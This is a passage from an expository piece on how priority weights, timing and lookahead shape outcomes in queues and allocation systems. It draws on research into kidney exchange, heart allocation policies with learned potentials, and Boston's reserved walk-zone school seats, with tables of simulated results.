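When two classes have equal loads, weights of 2 to 1 and the same exponential distribution of job lengths, the survey's formulas give a ratio of (3 − ρ) / (3 − 2ρ) for the total time jobs spend in the system. This equals the lottery's ratio of waits, and it again approaches 2 near full load.

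Verloop, Ayesta and Núñez-Queija (2011) explain in *Heavy-traffic analysis of a multiple-phase network with discriminatory processor sharing* why the weights have their full effect as the load approaches 100%. The total number of jobs still fluctuates, but the mix of classes settles into fixed proportions. Each class must receive capacity equal to its load, or its jobs would pile up without limit. A class's share of the capacity is proportional to its weight times its number of jobs, so that number must be proportional to its load divided by its weight. If two classes have equal loads and weights of 2 to 1, the high-weight class has half as many jobs present. If jobs of both classes also arrive equally often, Little's law implies that high-weight jobs spend half as long in the system as low-weight ones. In a simulated example, the mix still varied considerably at 80% load but stayed close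 to the predicted proportions at 99%.

Weights make little difference to the relative delay of very large jobs. According to Altman and colleagues, a huge job takes about 1 / (1 − ρ) times as long as it would if it ran alone, whatever its weight. At 80% load (ρ = 0.8), that is about five times as long. The job stays so long that ordinary jobs arrive and finish in the meantime, and it gets the capacity they leave over.

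A related scheme, generalized processor sharing, attaches the weight to the class instead of to each member. It guarantees each class a minimum share of the processor, however many jobs the class has. In the two-group example, this would mean reserving two-thirds of the units for A and one-third for B. With equal arrivals, the reservation would keep the ratio of shares served at exactly 2, whether the supply was 26 or 117 units a year. But if A's arrivals tripled at a supply of 117, A's 78 units would serve only 26% of its members, while B's 39 units would serve 39% of B, so A would fall behind despite its stated advantage. Under the lottery, the ratio changes with the supply, but A stays ahead when its arrivals grow.

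### Why departures reverse the effect of scarcity

Scarcity strengthens the effect of weights on waiting times in a queue, but weakens it in a pool where some people leave without being served. In a queue, customers more often have rivals as load rises. Everyone still gets served, so the weights affect only how long they wait, and the ratio of waits under the lottery rises from 1 towards 2.

In the two-group example, the ratio of stays falls from 1.80 to 1.09 as the supply drops from 169 units to 26. With so few units, most people leave the pool without getting one, and members of both groups leave at the same rate. The weights then mainly affect who gets a unit at all.

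An organ waiting list is closer to the two-group example. More patients need organs than there are organs, so in queueing terms its load is above 100%, and the list would grow indefinitely if some patients didn't leave without a transplant. A shortage of kidneys might mostly widen the gap between high- and low-priority patients in their chances of getting a transplant, whereas a planner who relied on the queueing formulas would expect it to widen the gap in their waiting times.

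In *A Model for Deceased-Donor Transplant Queue Waiting Times*, Drekic, Stanford and colleagues model liver transplants as a queue. The "service time" of the patient at the head of the queue is the time until a suitable organ arrives. Patients leave at a rate proportional to the number waiting, whereas an earlier transplant model used a rate that did not depend on the length of the list. Patients can also deteriorate while they wait, and some then move from the regular queue to the priority queue. A shortage of organs can therefore increase the number of high-priority patients and weaken the advantage each of them has.

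### Priority for people who are hard to match

Most kidney exchanges give extra weight to hard-to-match patients. In *On Matching and Thickness in Heterogeneous Dynamic Markets*, Ashlagi, Burq and colleagues (2018) found that this priority may not affect how long these patients wait, depending on whether they make up more or less than half of arrivals.

In the model, agents arrive at random, each with an item to swap, as each patient in an exchange brings a donor. An easy-to-match agent accepts any other agent's item with a fixed probability, pE, such as 50%. A hard-to-match agent does so with a much smaller probability, pH, such as 0.2%. Both agents must accept for a swap to happen. The algorithm carries out a swap as soon as a new arrival makes one possible. If the new arrival could swap with either an easy-to-match or a hard-to-match agent, priority decides which kind it swaps with. No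 agent leaves without a swap.

Let λE and λH be the rates at which easy- and hard-to-match agents arrive. The researchers proved that, when hard-to-match agents have priority and pH is close to zero, their average wait is approximately

ln(λE / (λE − λH)) / (pE pH λH) if they are the minority of arrivals

ln(2λH / (λH + λE)) / (pH² λH) if they are the majority

If easy-to-match agents have priority instead, the formula stays the same when hard-to-match agents are the majority. When they are the minority, the proof shows only that they wait at least as long as before, but simulations suggest that they wait longer. With four hard-to-match and five easy-to-match arrivals per unit of time, hard-to-match agents waited an average of 388 units when they had priority and 534 when easy-to-match agents did.

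The difference comes from the pool. Two hard-to-match agents can swap with each other in only one case in 250,000 (0.2% of 0.2%), so when they are the minority, nearly all of them leave with an easy-to-match partner. Four out of every five easy-to-match arrivals must therefore find a hard-to-match partner. Each waiting hard-to-match agent suits a given newcomer with a probability of 0.1%, so the pool must hold about 1,610 of them (1 − 0.999¹⁶¹⁰ ≈ 0.8). By Little's law, they wait about 1,610 / 4, or 402 units of time, which is close to the simulated figure. The fifth easy-to-match arrival finds no hard-to-match partner and may have to wait. Priority matters if the next newcomer suits both that agent and a hard-to-match one.

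Now suppose that six hard-to-match agents arrive for every five easy-to-match ones. Even if every easy-to-match agent takes a hard-to-match partner, one in six hard-to-match agents is left over. This surplus can leave only through swaps between hard-to-match agents, which are so improbable that the pool grows to about 21,750 of them before swaps happen often enough to remove the surplus. An easy-to-match newcomer then has less than one chance in a billion of finding no partner among them. Easy-to-match agents therefore almost never wait, so a rule giving hard-to-match agents priority over them almost never applies.

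Methodist Hospital in San Antonio and the National Kidney Registry give high priority to compatible pairs, who could go ahead with a direct transplant if an exchange took too long. If most arrivals are hard to match, the theorem implies that this priority does not disadvantage hard-to-match patients.

But a programme that registers 180 pairs a year, roughly the rate at the Alliance for Paired Donation, another American exchange, would take about 120 years to enrol a pool of 21,750. Real patients would die or leave long before the pool reached that size. In a smaller pool, some easy-to-match patients would find no hard-to-match partner, and priority would matter again. Ashlagi and colleagues leave a full analysis of departures from the pool as an open question. The result also depends on how small pH is. If it were 2% instead of 0.2%, the pool would hold roughly 270 hard-to-match agents, and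 about one easy-to-match newcomer in 15 would find no partner among them.

The theorem also covers only two-way swaps, while chains account for more than 80% of transplants at the National Kidney Registry and the Alliance for Paired Donation. In a chain, two hard-to-match patients don't have to be compatible with each other's donors, so the pool stays far smaller even when such patients are the majority. The theorem applies more closely to countries such as France, Poland and Portugal, which don't allow the altruistic donations that start chains. Even for those countries, the model leaves out blood types, which make some swaps impossible rather than unlikely.

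With two-way swaps and a constant flow of easy-to-match agents, hard-to-match agents wait longer on average as more of them join, because they compete for the same partners. Their average wait starts to fall only when they outnumber easy-to-match arrivals by about 2.2 to 1 and swap with each other often enough. Merging two exchanges can therefore lengthen the wait for hard-to-match patients in one of them.

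### Blood type

Limited compatibility can also reverse the effect of a weight in the two-group lottery. Suppose A members can use only half of the 117 units, while B members can use all of them. An A member still has twice a B member's chance of getting any unit that both can use, but only about 46% of A gets a unit, compared with 71% of B.

Patients with type O blood, who can use only O organs, are in a similar position. Drekic and colleagues describe a "Blood Type O Problem", in which so many O organs go to patients of other types that O patients wait longer. A German study of kidney transplants found that O patients also die at higher rates. In late 2011, Eurotransplant, which coordinates organ sharing among several European countries, began requiring kidney donors and recipients to have identical blood types.

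According to an analysis that Drekic and colleagues summarise, matching only identical blood types in Canada would make type B patients wait about five times as long as type O patients, and type AB patients fifteen times as long. These figures fit Little's law. If each blood type has its own queue with the same load, the queues have about the same average length, so waits are longest where arrivals are rarest. Type O makes up 46% of Canadians, type B 9% and type AB 3%, and 46 is about five times 9 and fifteen times 3. The analysis left out patients who die or leave the list. Including them would probably narrow the gap, because a queue that loses many people this way cannot grow as long.

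Zilberstein and colleagues simulated several heart allocation policies on US patients and donors from April to December 2019. They compared the current system of urgency tiers, a composite allocation score, a rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most years of life to gain, and policies that also estimate the future value of keeping each patient in the pool. Under every policy, AB patients had the highest transplant rates, while O patients had the lowest rates and the highest risk of dying on the list. The researchers attribute this partly to O patients being the largest group in the pool and able to use only O hearts.

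The current rules give O patients some protection. Among equally urgent patients in the same distance band, an O heart goes to O and B patients before A and AB patients. But urgency often comes first, so an A patient in the most urgent tier is offered the heart before an O patient in the next tier at the same distance.

AB patients had their largest advantage under the composite score. Their death rate fell, but A and B patients died at higher rates per year of waiting. Nobody has set official weights for a heart score, so the researchers chose weights to maximise the years of life gained. A committee with other aims could produce a different pattern. The simulations also assumed that hospitals accept every heart they are offered. The policies that took future value into account produced more equal transplant rates among types A, B and AB, but O patients still had the lowest rate.

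## Choosing when and how often to decide

The effect a weight can have also depends on when the algorithm decides. Suppose two easy-to-match people, E and F, can swap with each other today. Tomorrow a hard-to-match person, H, will join the pool, and H can swap only with E. An algorithm that matches at once pairs E with F and leaves H without a partner. One that waits a day can pair E with H instead, which also matches two people but leaves F in the pool.

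If H has a weight of 1,000 and F has a weight of 1, the algorithm that waits chooses H. The algorithm that matches today never compares H with F, so H's weight has no effect, however large it is.

Waiting has a further advantage here, because F will probably find another partner soon and H may not. But the algorithm has no information that H is coming, and if E dies or leaves overnight, neither F nor H gets anything. If people who find no partner stay for a year on average, E's chance of leaving is about 0.3% in a day and about 8% in a month.

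### Greedy and patient matching

Akbarpour and colleagues compared two simple policies in their model of identical people who arrive at random. Greedy matching pairs each newcomer immediately with anyone compatible. Patient matching waits until someone is about to leave the pool, then looks for a partner for that person.

Let d be the number of compatible people who arrive, on average, during the time that someone without a partner would stay. In a large market, the share of people who perish is

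greedy: at least 1 / (2d + 1)

patient: at most about e^(−d/2) / 2

For example, suppose 1,000 people arrive in each period, stay for one period on average, and can trade with one in 50 of the others, so d is 20. Over 1,000 periods, at least 23,800 of the million arrivals perish under greedy matching and at most 23 under patient matching.

The difference comes from the pool of people waiting. Under greedy matching, it holds at most about 35 people. No two of them can trade, because the algorithm would already have paired them, so anyone about to leave has no partner. Under patient matching, the pool holds between 500 and 1,000 people, and the chance that a given person is compatible with none of 500 others is about 1 in 24,000. But people also wait much longer. If a period is a year, the average stay is at least six months, compared with at most 13 days under greedy matching, by Little's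 law.

Patient matching works only if the planner knows who is about to leave. Without that warning, everyone who reaches the point of leaving is lost, so a larger pool loses more people, and no policy can get the share lost below 1 / (2d + 1). The warning doesn't help a greedy planner, whose pool contains no possible trades. Akbarpour and colleagues give the US liver score as an example of such a warning, because it predicts death within three months fairly accurately.

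Sometimes only the people waiting know how urgent their need is, and they have a reason to exaggerate it. The economists propose searching once for a match for anyone who reports being about to leave and, if the search fails, never matching that person again. Honesty is then close to the best strategy, provided people are fairly willing to wait and cannot see who else is in the pool. The rule would be harsh on a patient whose doctor honestly overestimated the urgency.

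The result also depends on how people leave. In this model, someone who arrived today is as likely to leave tomorrow as someone who has waited for months. With an average stay of a year, about 2% of people would leave within a week of arriving, before many partners could arrive. Bäumler, Bullinger and colleagues (2022) proved in *Superiority of Instantaneous Decisions in Thin Dynamic Matching Markets* that if everyone is sure to stay for some minimum time, greedy matching also loses an exponentially small share. Greedy matching needs no warning of departures, and it keeps the pool small. In simulations where everyone could stay for exactly the same time, the two policies lost about the same share.

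Bäumler and colleagues suggest that a fee for joining or cancelling could ensure that participants stay for a minimum time. That might work for a website where people trade goods, but it can't prevent a patient from dying in the first week.

Both papers consider how long people wait as well as how many find partners. But everyone in their models is identical, so neither can show which groups gain from waiting.

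### When most people are hard to match

A model of identical people also fits kidney exchange badly. Ashlagi, Nikzad and Strack (2019), in *Matching in Dynamic Imbalanced Markets*, examined 4,132 patient-donor pairs from three American programmes. Only about 8% of the pairs had no possible partner, but even the largest set of two-way swaps covered only about 60% of all pairs. In a large pool of identical people, nearly everyone can be matched at the same time if nearly everyone has a possible partner, so no such model can reproduce both figures.

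Their own model has two types of agents. Easy-to-match agents can swap with either type, while hard-to-match agents, who are the majority, can swap only with easy-to-match ones. The chance that two agents are compatible stays fixed as the market grows, whereas it shrinks in Akbarpour and colleagues' model.

As in the earlier model with a hard-to-match majority, so many hard-to-match agents accumulate that an easy-to-match newcomer almost always finds a compatible one already waiting. The pool is therefore large without any deliberate delay, and the number of easy-to-match arrivals limits the number of swaps. The economists proved that in a large enough market, greedy matching gives both types match chances and waiting times as good as under any other policy.

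The table gives the model's predictions for a large market where 2.33 hard-to-match agents arrive for each easy-to-match one and agents who find no partner stay 360 days on average. Under monthly batching, arrivals accumulate for a month before the algorithm decides on them together. The figures for this policy are the best it can achieve.

| Policy | Easy-to-match agents matched | Hard-to-match agents matched | Average wait, easy | Average wait, hard |
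|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 43% | 0 days | 205 days |
| Monthly batches | 96% | 41% | 15 days | 212 days |
| Patient | 100% | 43% | 0 days | 360 days |

Under all three policies, a hard-to-match agent is 43% as likely to be matched as an easy-to-match one. Timing does change how long people wait, and with batching a few leave unmatched before the next run. The choice between E, F and H rarely arises in such a market, because E would already have been matched with another hard-to-match agent.

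The two models also lead to different conclusions partly because the researchers measure success differently. In Akbarpour and colleagues' example, greedy matching loses about a thousand times as many people as patient matching. But it serves 97.6% of arrivals, compared with almost 100% for patient matching, a difference of 2.4 percentage points.

### Holding back the easy swaps

Highly sensitised patients may be compatible with only a handful of the donors who join over several years. *Kidney Exchange in Dynamic Sparse Heterogenous Pools* (Ashlagi, Jaillet and Manshadi, 2018) models a pool with many such patients. Patient-donor pairs arrive one at a time, and the algorithm either looks for swaps after each arrival or waits for a batch.

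If only two-way swaps are possible, short waits barely increase the number of matches. No possible swaps remain in the pool after each run, and a small batch of newcomers creates only a few new ones. These swaps rarely involve the same pair, so the algorithm has little to choose between. The number of matches rises substantially only if each batch contains a sizeable fraction of all the pairs that will ever arrive. With three-way cycles, short waits can help under some conditions, because an easy-to-match pair that stays a little longer can complete a cycle with a highly sensitised patient and another easy-to-match pair.

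Almost all the extra matches go to highly sensitised patients, because the others nearly always find a partner whatever the size of the batch. In this model, waiting long enough increases the number of people matched and raises the share of them who are hard to match.

The researchers also considered an algorithm that matches highly sensitised patients as soon as it can but delays swaps between two easy-to-match pairs. This rule would have saved E for H. With two-way swaps, it too produces many more matches only if the delay is long.

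The model favours waiting because nobody ever leaves without a transplant, so a year's delay never removes a patient's chance of a match. Even so, the researchers found that matches can be increased substantially without waiting, by adding a single chain begun by one altruistic donor and having the algorithm decide after every arrival.

### How often kidney exchanges should run

American kidney exchanges gradually moved away from roughly monthly runs, and by 2019 the National Kidney Registry and the Alliance for Paired Donation were searching for matches every day. Programmes in Canada, Australia and the Netherlands searched every three or four months. Some practitioners worried that frequent runs would harm highly sensitised patients by matching their potential partners with others first.

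Simulations with real patient data give little support for waiting. Ashlagi, Anderson and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Matching Frequency in Kidney Paired Donation*, used data on 473 pairs and 30 altruistic donors who had joined the National Kidney Registry over two years. Matching daily, monthly or at intervals in between produced the same number of matches, and matching yearly produced less than 10% more.

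The 2019 study simulated a steady flow of one pair a day, drawn from 1,364 pairs in the same registry. Unmatched pairs left after an average of 360 days, and the simulation allowed only two-way swaps.

| Policy | Pairs matched | Average time in the pool | Average time to a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.1% | 204 days | 92 days |
| Monthly batches | 41.5% | 209 days | 115 days |
| Patient | 43.9% | 279 days | 198 days |

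Patient matching served slightly more pairs but kept them in the pool for 75 days longer on average, and it required the planner to know exactly when each pair would leave. More arrivals made a larger difference than any change in timing. With four pairs arriving a day instead of one, greedy matching served 48.5% of them.

*The effect of match-run frequencies on the number of transplants and waiting* (2017) covers the Alliance for Paired Donation and Methodist Hospital in San Antonio. Longer intervals between match runs again brought no more transplants, even though these simulations allowed for refused offers and failed laboratory tests. Itai Ashlagi is an author of all three studies, and two use data from the same registry, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. Barkel and colleagues report that Monteiro and others (2021) found that giving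 more weight to short waits reduced the number of transplants. They also warn that simulation results in this field depend heavily on modelling assumptions.

Who receives the kidneys can change even when the total does not, but the evidence on this is more limited. According to Barkel and colleagues, easy-to-match pairs may leave before the next run if runs are infrequent. In the 2019 study, Ashlagi and colleagues calculated each registry pair's chances separately and found that most were similar under greedy and patient matching. Greedy matching seemed slightly better for hard-to-match pairs and slightly worse for easy-to-match ones, the opposite of what the practitioners feared.

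However, that comparison defines "hard to match" by blood type, while the practitioners were worried about antibodies, and the two measures can conflict. In the registry, patients in pairs with easy-to-match blood types were more sensitised on average than patients in hard-to-match pairs, and over 40% had less than a 5% chance of being able to accept a random donor's tissue type.

The studies that varied priority as well as timing are more relevant to sensitised patients. In the 2013 simulations, Ashlagi and colleagues calculated each pair's "match power" by multiplying the fraction of donors its patient can accept by the fraction of patients its donor suits, then by 10,000. Giving more weight to pairs with low match power produced more matches among the hardest-to-match pairs without changing the total. In the 2017 simulations, too, priority was more effective than longer intervals at getting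 transplants for highly sensitised patients.

These results suggest that priority can work even when runs are frequent. The earlier theorem that priority stops mattering when most arrivals are hard to match assumes a much larger pool than these programmes have. A highly sensitised patient usually stays for many runs, and the priority weight can help whenever a compatible donor appears whose kidney someone else could also use. The weight can't help if the only suitable partner leaves before the patient arrives, as happens to H.

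### Deciding on several hearts together

The studies so far treat every match as equally good. If some matches are much better than others, waiting can improve the quality of matches even when it does not increase their number.

In this invented example, a type O heart becomes available today and a type A heart tomorrow. One A patient would gain ten years of life from either heart, and another A patient would gain four. An O patient, who can use only the O heart, would gain nine. An algorithm that allocates each heart as it arrives gives the O heart to the first A patient and the A heart to the second, for a total of 14 years. If it waits and considers both hearts together, it gives the O heart to the O patient and the A heart to the first A patient, for a total of 19. Two people receive hearts either way, but waiting gives one to the O patient instead of the second A patient.

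*Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of batching on US data. Doctors can keep a brain-dead donor stable for a day or two, but hearts from donors whose circulation has stopped must be allocated immediately. The simulated algorithm waited until it had a full batch of brain-dead donors or until 48 hours had passed since the first one. It then chose the assignment with the largest total gain in years of life.

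| Month in 2019 | Life years gained, one donor at a time | Change with batches of 2 | Batches of 3 | Batches of 4 | Batches of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,544 | +7 | −3 | +37 | +39 |
| February | 1,890 | −16 | −3 | +19 | +20 |
| March | 1,848 | +20 | +33 | +55 | +57 |

Batches of up to five added 20 to 57 life years a month, or 1% to 3%. Smaller batches sometimes did worse than no batching. This can happen because the algorithm finds the best assignment for each batch but doesn't account for how that assignment changes the pool for the next one.

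Three months is a short test for gains of this size. In a related experiment with the same simulator, where hospitals could refuse hearts, the monthly total for a single policy had a standard deviation of 30 to 46 life years between runs. The batching results also assume that hospitals accept every heart and that every donor stays stable while the batch fills.

Anagnostides and colleagues report only total life years and leave fairness between groups to future work. Batching might help O patients, as it does in the example, or it might favour the patients with the most years to gain.

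### Filling reserved places in order

Even when everyone is present and the algorithm runs only once, the order in which it fills places can determine who gets them. From 1999, Boston's public schools reserved half the seats at each school for children who lived nearby, in its "walk zone". The other half were open to everyone, and lottery numbers ranked children who had the same priority. *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013) quotes the official policy's reasons for this split: reserving every seat would have limited choice too much, especially for families with no school nearby, but parents who wanted a local school also deserved consideration.

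*Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018) explains why the reserved seats had so little effect. Suppose a school has 100 seats and 200 applicants, half of them from the walk zone. If no seats are reserved, the 100 applicants with the best lottery numbers get in, and about 50 of them are from the walk zone.

Boston filled the reserved seats first. They went to the 50 walk-zone children with the best numbers, who would have won seats anyway. The other 50 walk-zone children, whose numbers were worse than 100, then lost the open seats to 50 children from outside the zone. The school admitted 50 children from each group, the same as it would have with no reserved seats.

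If the school fills the open seats first, about 25 go to each group. The 50 reserved seats then go to walk-zone children who do not yet have a place, so walk-zone children get about 75 seats and the other children get about 25. The order matters because walk-zone children can take either kind of seat.

Dur and colleagues re-ran Boston's assignments for 2009 to 2012 under different rules. The table shows the percentage of applicants who got a place at a school in their own walk zone, for two kindergarten grades (K1 and K2) and grade 6.

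| Rule | K1 | K2 | Grade 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserved seats | 46.2% | 47.2% | 39.1% |
| Half reserved, as Boston did it | 47.2% | 48.5% | 39.7% |
| Half reserved, open seats first | 54.8% | 54.5% | 43.2% |
| All seats reserved | 57.4% | 56.5% | 44.5% |

For K1, Boston reserved half the seats and filled those first, which achieved only about 9% of the effect of reserving every seat. Filling the open seats first would have achieved 77%. Boston could have got roughly the same results by reserving 5% to 10% of seats and filling the open ones first.

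A new lottery for the open seats would not have solved the problem. In the 100-seat example, the 50 remaining walk-zone children would have average luck again, but 100 children from outside the zone would still outnumber them, so they could expect about 17 of the 50 open seats. In Boston's data, separate lotteries raised the K1 figure only to 48.4%.

The order in which reserved and open seats are filled affects how many seats the group gets. Filling reserved seats first guarantees the group a minimum, which has little effect if its members would have won that many seats anyway. Filling them last adds seats to those the group wins in open competition. A policy that reserves "half the seats" without setting the order could be read either way.

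Boston had not intended to weaken its policy. When the economists' findings became public, supporters of neighbourhood schools were upset that the reserved seats had done so little, while supporters of wider choice wanted to keep the existing order or abolish the reserved seats. The superintendent proposed abolishing them, partly because a new system already limited families to schools fairly close to home. The change took effect for the 2013–14 school year.

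Kidney exchanges can have a similar unstated order of priority. Several sets of transplants may be equally good by a programme's stated criteria, but the software must return only one. Demeulemeester and others (2025) found that a standard solver returns some of these sets more often than others, so patients with equal claims under the rules can have unequal chances of being selected. They proposed several algorithms to reduce this imbalance.

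## Choosing how far ahead the algorithm looks

An algorithm can also protect people who have few chances by considering what each candidate might still receive later, which does not require delaying any decision. Zilberstein and colleagues give the example of two patients waiting for a heart. An O heart arrives first and an A heart second. Patient 1 has type AB blood and would gain ten years of life from either heart. Patient 2 has type O blood, can use only the O heart and would gain nine years from it.

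A myopic policy, which considers only the present decision, gives the O heart to patient 1, who would gain 10 years from it, rather than patient 2, who would gain 9. The A heart then goes to waste because patient 2 cannot use it, so the total is 10 years. A policy that looks ahead gives the O heart to patient 2 and the A heart to patient 1, for a total of 19 years. Looking ahead would still be better if patient 2 stood to gain only 1 year, since the total would be 11.

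In practice nobody knows that an A heart is coming. Let q be the chance that patient 1 survives to receive another heart, and suppose that patient 2 would never get another. Serving patient 2 first then yields 9 + 10q years on average, while serving patient 1 first yields 10, so serving patient 2 first is better if q is above 10%. If patient 2 would gain only one year, q would have to be above 90%. The right choice depends on a forecast of q, and patient 1 bears the risk that the forecast is wrong.

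### Potentials

A potential is a learned estimate of the future value of keeping someone in the pool. The algorithm subtracts it from the value of serving that person now:

adjusted score = immediate utility − potential

Suppose patient 1 has a 60% chance of getting a later heart and patient 2 has a 20% chance. Their potentials are 0.6 × 10 = 6 and 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. Their adjusted scores are then 10 − 6 = 4 and 9 − 1.8 = 7.2, so patient 2 gets the heart.

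With two patients, this subtraction is exact. Serving patient 1 yields 10 years plus the 1.8 that patient 2 can expect later, or 11.8. Serving patient 2 yields 9 years plus the 6 that patient 1 can expect later, or 15. The difference of 3.2 years equals the difference between the adjusted scores. In a larger pool the method is only approximate, because patients compete for the same future hearts. Ten AB patients may each have a good chance of getting the next A heart if the other nine are ignored, but only one can have it.

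An algorithm that uses potentials still runs myopically. It compares the people who are eligible now and selects the one with the highest score. It accounts for the future only through the potentials, which the designers work out beforehand.

### How the potentials are learned

The idea of potentials comes from work on kidney exchange. *Robust Dynamic Optimization with Application to Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, 2014) explains that the US national programme ran its matching every week and maximised the number of patients matched in that run. Algorithms that looked further ahead usually generated many possible futures before each decision, with random arrivals and departures, and chose the action that did best across them. For a large exchange, this could take more computing power than anyone had.

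In *Dynamic Matching via Weighted Myopia with Application to Kidney Exchange*, Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2012) proposed doing the heavy computation once, in advance. Their algorithm first learns potentials. Each run then solves an ordinary matching problem that subtracts the potentials of everyone matched from the total. In experiments, the algorithm matched more patients than myopic matching. It could also handle exchanges orders of magnitude larger than the earlier forward-looking algorithm could.

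In kidney exchange, a pair's potential includes its value to other people, because every patient brings a donor. An altruistic O donor has a high potential because they could start a long chain later. An O patient with an A donor has a low potential because the pair is hard to match and can help few others. The algorithm therefore tends to save the altruistic donor for a good opportunity and match the O patient as soon as it can.

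Dickerson and Sandholm (2015) extended the method in *FutureMatch*. Experts choose only the goal, such as making transplanted kidneys last as long as possible. The system estimates from US transplant records since 1987 how much each possible transplant would contribute to that goal, and then learns 20 potentials. Sixteen are for the combinations of patient and donor blood type, and four are for altruistic donors of each type. The final weight of a possible transplant is

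w × (1 − P₁ − P₂)

where w is its contribution to the goal, P₁ is the potential of the pair or altruist giving the kidney, and P₂ is the potential of the pair receiving it.

Both systems learn by trial and error. A search program called SMAC proposes a set of potentials, simulates the exchange with them, and uses the result to choose the next set. In a class presentation on FutureMatch, Webster (2018) describes tests with 24 weekly runs on pools sampled from real data. In pools of 500, FutureMatch made a median of three more matches than myopic matching. Potentials may not account for all of that gain, because FutureMatch, unlike the myopic algorithm, also allowed for the chance that a match would fall through.

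For hearts, Zilberstein and colleagues replaced trial and error with imitation:

1. A solver looks back over a period with full knowledge of every donor, every patient and every change in their condition. It finds the allocation that would have gained the most years of life, which takes seconds.
2. For each heart, the researchers record which patient the solver chose and who else could have received it.
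3. They adjust the potentials until the solver's choice tends to have the highest adjusted score.

This takes minutes, whereas SMAC has to simulate the whole waiting list for every set of potentials it tries. The speed makes more complicated potentials practical. They range in complexity from one number for each blood type to a neural network with 34 inputs, including the patient's location, the donor's blood type, the expected gain and the current mix of blood types on the list.

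A large network can memorise a short historical record instead of learning general patterns. The researchers therefore created artificial histories from the first three months of 2019. They drew donors and patients at random and gave them new arrival times, but kept the course of each patient's illness. Without this extra data, one version of the 34-input network gained about 3,259 life years a month in later tests, fewer than the 3,280 gained by a policy with no foresight.

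### What foresight added for hearts

The researchers tested their potentials in the simulations of April to December 2019 described earlier. They measured the gain from each transplant as the patient's predicted survival with the heart minus predicted survival without it.

| Policy | Ranks patients by | Mean life years gained a month | Share of perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current US rules | Urgency, blood type, distance and waiting time | 1,422 | 41% |
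| Composite allocation score with optimised weights | Weighted sum of attributes | 2,354 | 68% |
| Myopic | Predicted life years gained | 3,280 | 94% |
| Best potentials | Predicted life years gained, minus potential | 3,302 | 95% |
| Perfect foresight | Full knowledge of the future | 3,475 | 100% |

A myopic policy gained 1,858 more life years a month than the current rules by choosing based on predicted life years. Adding the best potentials to that policy gained another 22 a month. In this setting, the choice of what to score mattered far more than the length of the lookahead.

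The composite score is further evidence for this. The researchers chose its weights by imitating the same omniscient solver, so its training used as much hindsight as that of the potentials. It still gained 926 fewer life years a month than the myopic policy. The score could not use predicted life years, and no weighting of the other attributes made up for that.

The gap between the current rules and the other policies partly reflects the choice of measure. The current rules are mainly meant to prevent deaths among the sickest patients, and overall death rates on the waiting list were similar under all the policies. The predictions are also weak. In the 2025 heart study by Anagnostides and colleagues, a similar model of survival after a transplant ranked pairs of patients correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The myopic policy selects patients with high predictions,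 and the simulation then treats them as if they had come true. Some of the 1,858 life years therefore probably come from prediction errors.

The gain from potentials was small but consistent. The best network beat the myopic policy in all nine months, by between 2 and 40 life years and by 22 on average. Perfect foresight would have added 195 a month, so the network achieved about 11% of the possible improvement. Nobody knows how much of the rest is achievable without knowing the future. Four fixed numbers, one for each blood type, were enough to add 17 of the 22 life years.

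Anagnostides and colleagues had already used SMAC to learn blood-type potentials from the first three months of 2019. Over the next nine months, these potentials gained about 31 more life years a month than a myopic policy, or 1.6%, although they did worse in November. When Zilberstein and colleagues used SMAC to learn blood-type potentials, the gain was only 12 life years a month, or 0.4%. Over the same nine months, the myopic policy itself gained an average of 1,954 life years a month in the first study and 3,280 in the second, so how researchers model survival affects the totals much more than potentials do.

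Because both studies assume that hospitals accept every heart, their potentials are probably too high. A patient who is passed over today may not receive the later heart assumed in calculating the potential. The 2025 simulation also makes waiting look safer than it is. Some patients who received a heart in reality did not receive one in the simulation. No record shows what would have happened to them, so the researchers assumed that their condition would stay the same.

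### When a greedy policy is nearly optimal

The two-patient example makes foresight look more valuable than it usually is, because no other patient could use the A heart. If a third patient, who has type A blood, would gain eight years from it, the myopic policy gains 10 + 8 = 18 years and the forward-looking one still gains 19. Looking ahead then adds only one year to the total, but it determines whether the O patient or the third patient gets a heart. A small improvement in the total can therefore come with a large change in realized priority.

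Theory also suggests that looking ahead can add little to the total. Zilberstein and colleagues cite *On the Optimality of Greedy Policies in Dynamic Matching* (Kerimov, Ashlagi and Gurvich, 2025), which studies a market where people of a limited number of types arrive at steady rates and wait until they find a partner. The planner uses the average arrival rates to work out which kinds of match belong in the best long-run plan, and forbids the rest. The paper proves that a suitable greedy policy, which makes permitted matches as soon as they are possible, then stays close to the best result achievable with hindsight.

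For example, if AB patients could rely on getting enough A, B and AB hearts, such a plan would forbid giving them O hearts. The planner has already looked ahead when drawing up the list of permitted matches, so the greedy policy needs no forecast at each decision. The guarantee weakens when a small change in arrival rates would change the plan, and it doesn't cover people who die while they wait.

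A different theorem covers policies that plan for groups of similar patients. In *Near-Optimal Dynamic Matching via Coarsening with Application to Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) sort patients into clusters whose members would gain about the same from any given heart. They calculate in advance how often each kind of heart should go to each cluster. When a heart arrives, a lottery weighted by those frequencies selects a cluster, and any member still waiting can receive it. Random fluctuations in supply affect a large cluster less than a single patient. They proved that the policy's results approach those possible with perfect foresight as the clusters grow, provided the members of each cluster are similar enough.

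The paper puts the guarantee at about 90% of what perfect foresight would achieve for clusters of 100 patients. But its formula gives about 65% for that size, even if the members of a cluster are identical, and reaches 90% only at about 1,700 patients. The practical case for the policy therefore depends on the paper's simulations of January to June 2019, in which the policy achieved 91% of perfect foresight, compared with 51% for the current rules.

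A version that planned for each patient separately achieved only 63%. The myopic policy's 94% comes from a different experiment and different months, so the figures are not directly comparable. But they are not evidence that planning ahead by cluster does better than giving each heart to the patient with the most to gain.

### A potential as an unstated weight

A potential lowers the claim of people who have other chances, so it works as a priority weight even if nobody describes it as one. Suppose an AB patient's potential is three years higher than an O patient's. The AB patient gets an O heart only if it would give them at least three more years of life than it would give the O patient. A committee could get the same result by giving O patients a three-year bonus, but it would probably have to defend that bonus in public.

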